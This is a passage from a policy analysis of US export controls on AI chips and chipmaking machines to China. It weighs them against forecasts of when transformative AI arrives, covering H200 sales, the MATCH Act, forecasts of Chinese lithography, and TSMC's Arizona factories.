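This argument is strongest for arrival between 2028 and 2030, and weaker for 2027. New sales from December 2026 onward come too late to have much influence on the models that Chinese companies finish in 2027. Refusing sales would mainly limit how many copies of their AI those companies could run in the second half of that year.

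The chips in Hong Kong are an exception, because they have already been made and shipped. They could be running in 2027 if Beijing let them in. Washington probably has little control over that decision, since its export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China.

If AI arrives in 2027, the rule on rented chips is the more useful measure, because it can take away compute that Chinese companies are using today. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad. A chip-rental executive thought the rule might free up one gigawatt, which would be about 1.2 million H100 equivalents in GB200 chips, or twice the stock in Hong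 Kong.

### If AI arrives late

Chips sold in 2026 will be out of use by 2035, so selling them gives China almost no direct advantage if AI arrives then. Refusing to sell them could still have a lasting effect, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can spend the money on better designs. Engineers will also write more software for Chinese chips, which makes them easier for the next customer to adopt. Huang made this case for years, arguing that the United States was harming its own industry by giving up the Chinese market.

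The argument works only if sales of American chips take customers away from Chinese chipmakers, and the Chinese government has mostly prevented that. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the government would rather build demand for China's own chips than depend on better ones from Nvidia. If it admits foreign chips only where domestic ones fall short, the sales give China compute without taking much business from its chipmakers.

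American policy has also been too unstable to discourage China from investing in its own chip industry. Looser controls would do so only if Chinese buyers expected them to last, and a company that saw Washington ban the H20, allow it again three months later and then license the H200 would be unwise to count on a steady American supply.

Nvidia barely needs the revenue from the chips it is licensed to sell to China, which brought in about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre sales it reported for the quarter. While AI chips are scarce, it can probably use the same production capacity to make chips for other customers.

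The late-arrival argument applies more strongly to the rule on rented chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, roughly five or six times what licensed sales to China would bring in at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia could also lose customers in Southeast Asia, where data centres that want Chinese clients now have a reason to buy from other chipmakers. A government that thinks AI is at least ten years away should worry more about the rental rule than about the H200.

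### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

People disagree about more than when advanced AI will arrive. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, ask three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for an extended period, whether a country that falls behind can easily catch up, and whether China is really racing to build the most advanced AI. Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest a strategy for each.

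| AI progress | Catching up | China | What it means for export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten at every layer of the chip supply chain, as far as the US can enforce |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect compute, models and key staff |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy time |
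| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | The US might use a brief lead to block others |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Still valuable, if they don't hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Share access with partners but keep critical parts at home |
| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, and possibly harmful |
| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | No particular role; the contest is over whose AI the world uses |

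Sullivan, who helped design the controls, called the H200 decision "nuts". But the matrix gives less support to permanent strict controls than that remark suggests. In scenarios where catching up is easy, he and Feldman see limited use for them even if superintelligence is possible.

The matrix has no dates, so superintelligence in 2027 and in 2040 fall in the same row, although a chip sold today could affect only the earlier one. Someone who expects it in 2040 should plan the next several years of chip sales as if progress had levelled off, and change course when that stops being true. Sullivan and Feldman similarly want officials to choose the most likely world as a base case, hedge against the most dangerous ones and update the odds as evidence comes in.

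Segal also argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops. He notes that many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably with scale, which could bring superintelligence in three to five years. On that forecast, superintelligence could arrive well within the working life of chips sold now.

### The Brookings argument without its premise

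The Brookings commentary, from February 2026, uses Sullivan and Feldman's first question to defend the H200 decision. It accepts that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and required chips that only the United States had. But it argues that superintelligence is much less likely to be close than people thought in 2022, because scaling "seems to have hit a wall". If superintelligence is not close, it argues, controls shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace American ones there.

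The commentary claims both that AI progress has slowed and that larger training runs no longer drive it. The first claim looks less plausible now, given AI's mathematical results since then and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in October. Kaplan's figures on the modest size of most 2026 Claude training runs give some support to the second. If China can build strong models with modest training runs, denying it chips achieves less, however close superintelligence is.

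The argument is also conditional, so a bad premise does not necessarily defeat it. Ord and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both consider arrival after 2035 more likely than not. People with those forecasts can accept that superintelligence is probably not imminent without believing that AI has stalled, but they still need to know whether it follows that controls should be loosened.

Brookings's conclusion doesn't follow from the matrix, because Sullivan and Feldman think controls remain valuable without superintelligence if China is racing and catching up is hard. Brookings therefore also has to show that catching up is easy. Its best evidence is GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that writes code about as well as some American systems and relied entirely on Chinese chips. This shows a Chinese company can build a good model without Nvidia. But serving the model to hundreds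 of millions of people, or running large numbers of AI agents, takes far more chips, and the controls could still limit that.

The decision also depends on how large the gains and losses are. Let p be the probability that AI arrives while today's chips still matter, roughly by the end of 2031. Selling them is worthwhile if:

benefit of selling if AI arrives later ÷ cost of selling if it arrives by then > p ÷ (1 − p)

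Ord puts the chance of arrival in the first five years at about 20%, so the benefit would have to be more than a quarter of the cost. At 50% the benefit would have to exceed the cost, and at 80% it would have to be more than four times the cost. A forecaster who thinks early arrival unlikely could therefore support sales that bring only a modest long-term benefit. But while Beijing keeps out the chips that would compete with its own, the long-term benefit may be close to zero, which would make the sales hard to justify on any forecast.

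### Too late for 2027, irrelevant by 2035?

Some critics reject chip policy on any timeline. If AI takes off within a year or two, they argue, the location of the important chips is already settled. If it develops slowly and adds a few percentage points to economic growth, the countries that use it well will gain most, whoever owns the chips. They also expect chips to end up wherever they are most profitable, through smuggling and rental, so a ban would work like a tax and only change the price.

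Limits on chips start to affect AI systems within one or two years. Limits on chipmaking machines take about five, because they first have to reduce the number of chips a country can make. A government that adopted both in 2025 could expect the chip limits to affect Chinese AI from about 2027 and the machine limits from about 2030. Chip limits can therefore matter even on fairly short timelines, but critics can still argue that machine limits adopted now would come too late if AI arrives in 2029.

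In China, using AI and owning chips are closely connected, but the argument about long timelines assumes they are separate. Chinese companies face obstacles to using American models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they rely mostly on Chinese ones, whose developers are short of compute. Fewer chips in China therefore mean less AI for Chinese factories and offices to use. Even if both countries had equally good models, ten times as much compute would let American companies run ten times as many AI agents.

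Export controls can still be useful when they leak. Russia kept selling oil under sanctions in 2024 and 2025, but for about $15 to $20 a barrel less than the benchmark price. Chips should be easier to control than oil, because a handful of companies make nearly all the best ones. Renting chips is also a poorer substitute for owning them than it first appears. Customers can't easily check whether someone has tampered with a chip, so they care which country it is in and who runs the data centre.

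The critics have a stronger case when they argue that controls do political harm. If AI arrives very soon, the most valuable thing the American and Chinese governments could do might be to cooperate on keeping it under human control, and a fight over chips makes that harder. Sullivan and Feldman face the same difficulty, because they want the tightest controls in a scenario where they also suggest a mutual agreement to limit development, which they admit would be fragile. Controls might give China a reason to negotiate, or convince it that the United States wants to win rather than slow down. Neither the matrix nor the forecasts show which is more likely.

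### Uses that don't depend on the date

AI can already help with cyber operations, surveillance and military planning. If those uses are harmful enough, they justify controls even if transformative AI never arrives. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, relied partly on this reasoning when he welcomed the rental rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He argued that the rule would keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" as well as protect the American lead.

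In the calculation above, harm from present uses makes selling less attractive for everyone, including people who think AI will arrive late. A chip delivered in 2027 could contribute to such harm every year until about 2032.

How much extra chips would help their users in China depends on whether those users are short of them. A government hacking unit needs only a small part of a country's compute, and several Chinese internet companies already have about 10,000 H200s each, as well as older and domestic chips. Keeping another 600,000 out of China would not stop that unit from working, but it could limit uses that need huge numbers of chips, such as analysing video of a whole population or running millions of agents at once.

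For small-scale uses, checks on customers should matter more than limits on volume, but the H200 licences show how weak such checks can be. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD appear on the US Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr, some approved buyers were added to the list only after their licences had gone through. A cloud company can also rent the same chip to civilian and military customers on the same day.

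The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced processors to prevent smuggling (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Tracking can show where a chip is, but not what its owner is doing with it. Current uses of the chips are therefore a good reason for some control under any AI timeline, but on their own a weak reason to restrict ordinary commercial sales in bulk.

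### How long a ban should last

Congress may soon ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, which would impose the ban for at least 18 months, is one of three chip-export bills due to be attached to the annual defence bill. The last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to this on December 3, and Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. The government could still license H200 sales case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

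If the ban began in January 2027, its 18-month minimum would end in July 2028. Because buyers need time to install chips and develop models, the first models to benefit from sales after that date would probably appear between mid-2029 and the start of 2031. An 18-month ban would therefore affect the race for about two and a half to four years. That covers most of the period in which the AI Futures Project expects the decisive events, but only a small part of Ord's distribution.

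A short ban that Congress can renew suits this uncertainty better than a permanent one, because the government can drop a ban within months, as it did with the H20, but can't recall chips Nvidia has already sold. A ban also risks losing Chinese customers for good, since companies that rewrite their software for domestic chips may not come back. That risk grows with each renewal, so the decision to renew for another 18 months should depend on whether AI still looks likely to arrive within the chips' working life.

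## China's own chip production and controls on chipmaking machines

Controls on chipmaking machines matter for longer than controls on finished chips, because a machine that China buys in 2027 could still be making new chips in 2035, while a chip bought the same year will probably be out of use by then. How much longer depends on when China can build good machines itself.

In the March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summed up the contest as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins". By "long" he meant about 2035. Dylan Patel had just argued that if AI earns enough to repay American companies for their data centres, the profits will pay for more computing power and China will fall further behind. If the returns disappoint, he argued, China will have time to build a complete domestic chip industry and could eventually outproduce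 the United States and its allies.

Dylan Patel agreed only partly with the slogan. He thinks the United States could pull ahead on AI revenue alone, without anyone building AGI, and he warned that estimates for 2035 have very wide margins of error. The claim depends on compute that companies have already installed or ordered if AGI arrives early, and on what Chinese factories will be able to make if it arrives in 2035. Lithography is the hardest part of that production.

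### Why lithography is the bottleneck

Lithography machines print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. A chipmaker coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it, and the machine projects a pattern from a kind of stencil onto the coating. The factory adds or removes material, then repeats the process for the next layer. An advanced wafer needs about 70 layers. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, which fit more transistors in the same space.

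Two kinds of machine matter most. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print chips of the 28 nm generation with one exposure per layer. They can reach 7 nm if the factory exposes some layers several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. To make chips below 7 nm efficiently, chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of a much shorter wavelength. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, now produces 2 nm chips. SMIC, its main Chinese counterpart, has tried to make 5 nm chips with DUV machines, but apparently too few of the chips work.

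The Dutch company ASML makes every commercial EUV machine and nearly all immersion DUV machines. According to Patel, making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about two million EUV exposures. One machine can do roughly 590,000 a year, so three and a half machines, costing $1.2 billion, can make a year's chips for a data centre costing about $50 billion. ASML makes only 60 to 70 EUV machines a year, and may reach only 100 by 2030 because its suppliers of mirrors and light sources cannot expand quickly. China has no EUV machines, and all its 7 nm and 14 nm production depends on ASML's DUV machines.

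### Dating China's machines by ASML's history

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with The Substrate, estimated when China could replace these machines. It forecasts two milestones: Chinese DUV machines making 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV machines making chips of 5 nm or better. Both require large-scale commercial use, so a prototype that prints a few working chips doesn't count. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019.

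The forecast uses two methods. The industry method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to go from early development to commercial production and adds it to the year China started. The product method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine of similar ability, then adds the time it took to get from that ASML machine to the milestone. The Chinese starting points come from SMEE, a company founded in 2002 to build DUV machines; Yuliangsheng, a newer firm linked to Huawei; and a government EUV project.

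| Milestone | Method | Time taken outside China | Start in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV | Industry, earliest | 30 years: first research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2002: SMEE founded | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV | Industry, latest | 27 years: ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2011: SMEE's first similar machine | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product, earliest | 8 years: ASML's 2007 machines to its 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2025: Yuliangsheng's 28 nm prototype | 2033 |
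| 7 nm DUV | Product, latest | 11 years: ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2025: same prototype | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry, earliest | 23 years: first EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2015: "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry, latest | 23 years: same | 2021: serious development begins | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product, earliest | 12 years: ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to 2020 | 2025: government prototype | 2037 |
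| 5 nm EUV | Product, latest | 14 years: ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to 2020 | 2025: same prototype | 2039 |

The paper uses the middle of each range as the median. For DUV, the median is about 2035 by either method. For EUV, it is 2041 by the industry method and 2038 by the product method.

These ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty because they reflect only different choices of dates from ASML's history and leave out the chance that China will work much faster or slower than ASML did. The two methods also use the same finishing dates, so their agreement on DUV is weak confirmation. The earliest industry date depends on counting every year since 2002 as progress, although SMEE doesn't seem to have sold any immersion machines in that time.

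### Reasons for earlier or later dates

China can skip some of ASML's mistakes. For example, ASML tried making EUV light from xenon before settling on tin droplets, and Chinese engineers already know that tin works. China has also hired people who built ASML's machines, and sources in the government's EUV project told Reuters that its prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and a team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart foreign components to learn how they work.

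Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML, whose suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable. China's main state chip fund has $48 billion for its current phase and targets lithography. Demand is also higher, since ASML's early customers bought tens of EUV machines a year, while Chinese factories might want more than 100.

Most of these advantages help with designing a machine and getting it to work once. Patel says ASML then needed another five to seven years to make EUV reliable enough for mass production. At that stage a chipmaker has to run the machines on real wafers and report what goes wrong, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to do this. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that no manufacturer had "ever dared to activate such a machine". An ASML machine, where a factory can get one, produces more chips with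 fewer faults. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep its EUV work going, but Chinese chipmakers are smaller and have less experience working out which step ruined a wafer.

Developing suppliers may be the slowest part of China's effort to build its own chipmaking machines. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, some of which led the world in optics or lasers before EUV existed. A weakness in one component can hold up everything else. Chinese companies also have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist used with immersion machines (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). A factory that used only Chinese machines would therefore still have to stop if Japan cut off its photoresist.

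AI could also bring the dates forward. Coding agents can already help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. If AI doubled the pace of Chinese lithography work from 2030 onwards, the median for EUV would move from 2038 to 2034 by the product method, and from 2041 to mid-2035 by the industry method. A forecast of transformative AI in 2035 implies very capable AI for several years before that, which is a reason to expect Chinese EUV sooner than ASML's history suggests. A full doubling may be unrealistic, because engineers would still have to run a machine for months to show that it is reliable.

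### The Chinese machines of 2026

Within weeks, news in July appeared to make the forecast out of date. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, which the forecast doesn't mention. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the news with the AI Futures Project's dates and reported that ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. The first customers were due to be the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory manufacturer CXMT.

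The machines, which are built for 28 nm chips, are far from the forecast's milestone. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Aishengna had delivered five, and chipmakers were still testing them. ASML makes hundreds of DUV machines a year.

The forecast already included a Chinese machine in 2027 comparable to one that ASML shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's is as good, it came a year early. ASML and TSMC took six to nine years to get from the 2009 machine to 7 nm. At that pace, China would get from its own machine to 7 nm between 2032 and 2035, instead of between 2033 and 2036. Deliveries alone therefore justify moving the DUV forecast about a year earlier. Large orders from SMIC for its own production lines would be much stronger evidence.

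In March, Patel was already more optimistic about China. He thought it would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV by 2030, and guessed it might build about 100 machines a year, roughly twice as many as it imported annually between 2021 and 2024. He also expected China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to be able to manufacture many yet.

His view is closer to the forecast than it sounds, because he didn't say that the domestic DUV machines would be making 7 nm chips at commercial scale. If China has a working EUV machine in 2030 and then takes five to seven years to reach mass production, as ASML did, mass production would start between 2035 and 2037, just before or at the start of the product method's range. A group of Chinese academics and chip executives has suggested similar goals for the national plan that runs to 2030: fully domestic production at 28 nm, stable production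 at 14 nm and a trial line at 7 nm. If China meets them, large-scale 7 nm production would follow in the early 2030s.

### Many older chips in 2035

If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will probably have just begun large-scale 7 nm production on its own DUV machines, and will not yet have commercial EUV unless AI has greatly sped up its development. China could be making many older chips but very few of the most advanced ones.

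By 2035, new factories would also have had little time to add to China's stock of chips. AI chips last about five or six years, so most of those running in 2035 will date from 2030 or later. If domestic machines reach large-scale production in 2034, only chips from the last year or so will have been made with them. The rest would have to come from factories using ASML's machines, or from abroad. So even if late arrival favours China, 2035 may be too early to give it much of an advantage, and the 2040s would suit it better.

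Whether China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them depends first on how many it can make. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, reviewed estimates of China's output in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in 2025. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output to 600,000 in 2026, which implies 300,000 in 2025.

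Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had slightly weaker specifications than Nvidia's H100. If Huawei met its plan for 2026, its output would be at most 2% of the roughly 30 million H100 equivalents the world added that year. SMIC's 7 nm lines also have to supply China's smartphone makers. Huawei's past output overstates what Chinese factories can do, because some of it came from Taiwan. The Cipher Brief describes how Huawei used shell companies to get about two million processor parts from TSMC, enough for about a million 910Cs at two per chip.

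McGuire expects the gap in quality between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to widen. According to the companies' published plans, the chip Nvidia releases in late 2027 will be 26 times as powerful as the one Huawei releases that year. Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia's expected output. Making them would take 11 million wafers, on generous assumptions about how many chips would work. TSMC's entire production is 17 million wafers a year.

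China doesn't need to match Nvidia to matter, though. With chips 26 times weaker than Nvidia's, it would need to make 2.6 of them for every Nvidia chip to produce a tenth as much computing power. That would be about 20 million chips a year, more than 30 times what Huawei plans to make in 2026. China might manage that with nine years, plenty of electricity and a hundred new lithography machines a year, but Nvidia's chips will also have improved by then.

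McGuire assumes that companies can combine weaker chips without losing performance. Patel explains why this overstates China's computing power. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and a tenth of that between racks, so splitting a large model across more chips slows it down. Based on raw speed, Nvidia's Blackwell chips should outperform the older H100 generation by two or three times, but the difference is nearer 20 times when they run a large DeepSeek model at a speed users would want.

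But Nvidia made that leap without moving to a smaller generation of transistors. Most of it came from better chip design and faster connections. Huawei could copy some of these improvements at 7 nm, and it already puts two processors in one package and links thousands of chips together. Large numbers of older chips would therefore be most useful for work that divides into many separate jobs, such as running millions of copies of a small model, and least useful for running the largest models quickly.

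### The backfire argument

Critics say the controls have sped up the industry they were meant to slow. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, while overall chip investment dipped. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

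The critics are right that controls push Chinese chipmakers toward domestic suppliers. Sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines have soared as chipmakers look for replacements for foreign equipment. The same could happen in lithography. Chinese factories didn't use SMEE's machines mainly because they could buy from ASML, and a ban would give SMEE's successors the customers, revenue and test data they lacked.

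China set out to make its own machines long before the controls. It founded SMEE in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before the Netherlands blocked the first sale. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely was never realistic, and that controls are a way to gain time. He doesn't believe Ren's 2028 goal for the most advanced chips.

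The argument depends on how many years of progress the controls add and when AI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that strict controls bring large-scale Chinese production of DUV machines forward from 2037 to 2034. If AI arrives before 2034, China does not yet have that production and has had fewer machines in the meantime. If AI arrives between 2034 and 2037, China has its own machines sooner but lacks the ones it would have imported, so it is better off only if the domestic machines outnumber the missing imports. If AI arrives after 2037, China has a larger and more experienced industry than it would have had without strict controls, and foreign governments have lost their leverage.

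On those assumptions, backfire is mainly a danger if AI arrives late. Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, therefore has to take it seriously, while someone nearly certain that AI will arrive by 2032 can mostly ignore it.

Tighter controls on chipmaking machines would reduce ASML's sales whether AI arrives by 2027 or by 2035. China accounted for about 16% of the company's sales in the first half of 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the proposed American law at up to $9 billion. Losing those sales would leave ASML with less to spend on better machines, although demand for EUV machines elsewhere should make up for some of the loss.

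### Today's rules and the MATCH Act

The Dutch government decides which machines ASML may export. It has allowed no EUV machines into China since the United States pressed it to block a sale in 2019. Later restrictions blocked many of the more advanced DUV models and limited which Chinese factories could import the rest. Some factories can still buy the NXT:1980Di, which the forecast treats as capable of 7 nm production. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted that the United States had made no substantial changes to its own controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

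Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026 to tighten the rules by law. The Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes the act's aim as denying China "chokepoint" equipment that it cannot build itself. By that standard, Aishengna's machines could within a few years weaken the case for restricting DUV equipment.

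The original bill would have banned all sales of DUV lithography machines to China and named five Chinese chip companies for special restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Its sponsors scaled it back after the industry objected, and a House committee approved it on April 22. The bill now covers immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) described it in late November. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, Washington could extend its control over foreign products that depend on American technology.

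The Dutch government told Politico that extending US control to ASML's sales in this way was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Like the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act is due to be attached to the annual defence bill. In early December it was close to passing.

### What machine controls are worth at each date

If the president signed the MATCH Act at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run until about the end of May 2027. Given the five-year delay estimated earlier for machine controls, a ban on new machines would start to affect Chinese AI around 2032. Ending support for existing machines could affect it much sooner, since lithography machines need spare parts and specialist engineers.

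| AI arrives | New ban on DUV sales | New ban on support | Existing EUV ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | No effect | Almost none, as it starts in mid-2027 at the earliest | Already limits the chips China can make |
| 2028–2035 | Useful from about 2032 | Possibly useful from 2028, until China can maintain the machines itself | Very useful throughout |
| After 2035 | Fades as Chinese DUV machines spread, and may backfire | Fades for the same reason | Useful until China has commercial EUV, perhaps 2037 to 2044 |

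A ban on DUV sales is therefore most useful if AI arrives between about 2032 and the mid-2030s. Ord's forecast gives somewhat less than a 20% chance of arrival in those years. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave 13% to the presidential term from January 2033 to January 2037. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts much of the probability before 2028, and the sales ban would probably come too late for an arrival that early. People who expect AI very soon thus have the least to gain from the bill's ban on sales, and more to gain from the part that ends support.

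The EUV ban matters across a far larger share of every forecast than DUV controls do, and it depends on Dutch export licences. If a dispute over DUV made the Dutch government less willing to enforce the EUV ban, the United States would lose more than it gained, whichever year AI arrives.

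## Chip factories in the United States and allied countries

Besides limiting what China can make, the United States can pay for chip factories of its own. Its main reason for doing so is that Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the world's advanced chips. A factory approved today will produce nothing by the end of 2027, but it could have been running for several years by 2035.

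A new factory might add to the world's supply of chips, and it would also insure against losing Taiwan's supply. Insurance is the stronger reason to build one, because a shortage of chipmaking machines may limit total output wherever the factories are.

### Arizona since 2020

TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American site in 2020, with a budget of $12 billion. The plan has since grown to $265 billion, but only one factory is producing chips.

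| Factory | Construction | Generation | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Site announced in 2020 | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Second | Under way by December 2022, building finished in 2025 | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | Began in April 2025 | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | By the end of the decade |
| Fifth | Began on December 4, 2026 | Not announced | No date |

Most of these dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but the date for the start of the third factory comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*. TSMC was still preparing the site for the fourth in July, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). James's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026) reported that at least four more 2 nm factories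 are due to follow.

TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and the second will have taken nearly five years from the start of construction. TSMC (2022) planned to open the second factory in 2026, but the date later slipped to 2028. In January, TSMC moved it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)). It now expects to start in the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's report on its October earnings call.

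These delays are normal for the industry. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts" (SemiWiki). On that schedule, a factory approved in December 2026 would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Even in Taiwan, where TSMC has the most experience, a 3 nm factory it announced in October will not start production until the first half of 2028 (Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026)).

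The second Arizona factory will also contribute little by the end of 2027. Its customers must first check that their designs work on the new production line, and the finished chips then have to reach a data centre.

Apple expects the first factory to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, but many of those are small chips for phones and watches. TSMC says only that the whole site will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. If one factory made 20,000 3 nm wafers a month, all for Nvidia's Rubin chips, it could supply about 4.4 gigawatts of capacity a year, since Patel estimates that each gigawatt needs about 55,000 of these wafers. He expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

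### From a wafer to a finished AI chip

An AI chip combines several pieces of silicon, including processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, in a single package. A separate packaging plant connects them. TSMC only began early construction of its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona in 2026, and it hasn't said which chips the plant will handle or when. Until it opens, AI processors made in Phoenix will depend mainly on packaging plants in Asia.

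Most high-bandwidth memory is also made in Asia. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. The rest belongs to Micron, an American company that makes most of its memory in Asia. Patel's figures imply that 4.4 gigawatts of Rubin chips would need about 740,000 memory wafers a year, three times the number of 3 nm wafers from the imagined factory.

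Packaging is a more urgent gap than memory for a government that wants to protect its supply of AI chips against the loss of Taiwan. South Korea's memory factories would survive a blockade of Taiwan, although a wider war could cut them off too. But an Arizona factory that has to send its wafers to Taiwan for packaging provides almost no protection. The government should therefore make sure that packaging plants open no later than the factories they serve.

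### Adding chips or moving them

Patel expects ASML's output of EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. The world had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March, and he expects about 700 by the end of the decade. If all 700 were used for AI chips, they could produce about 200 gigawatts' worth a year.

The imagined Arizona factory would need about eight EUV machines, a tenth of what Patel expects ASML to make in 2027. If ASML can already sell every machine it makes, those eight would otherwise go to factories elsewhere, so the subsidy would move chip production without increasing it. Total production could even fall for a while if the American factory takes longer to reach full output than those factories would.

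Factory space is scarce now, so a chip factory that opened today would add to the world's supply. But by the time a factory approved today opens, the shortage will be of chipmaking machines instead.

By 2035 the limit could have moved again. ASML's suppliers plan modest growth because they don't expect demand for hundreds of gigawatts of AI chips a year, and Patel thinks they are wrong. Large, firm orders might persuade them to expand, and factory subsidies could make those orders more certain. Paying the suppliers directly would be a surer way to raise total output. ASML makes the machine's light source in San Diego and another major component in Connecticut, so the US government could support both at home. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people work on them. Training more would take years, so this money too would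 mainly help if AI arrives in the 2030s.

### Insurance against losing Taiwan

Moving production is exactly what insurance requires, so the machine shortage doesn't weaken this argument. What matters is how likely a disruption is before AI arrives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year brings the same chance of an event that stops Taiwan's chip exports:

chance of at least one disruption = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years

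If the chance of a disruption is 2% a year, the chance of at least one is 2% after one year and about 17% after nine. The table counts from the end of 2026. Its last column gives the chance that the first disruption comes between 2031 and 2035, when a factory that takes four years to open would be running.

| Yearly risk | By end of 2027 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2035 | First disruption in 2031–2035 |
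|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 37% | 18% |
| 5% for two years, then 1% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 4% |

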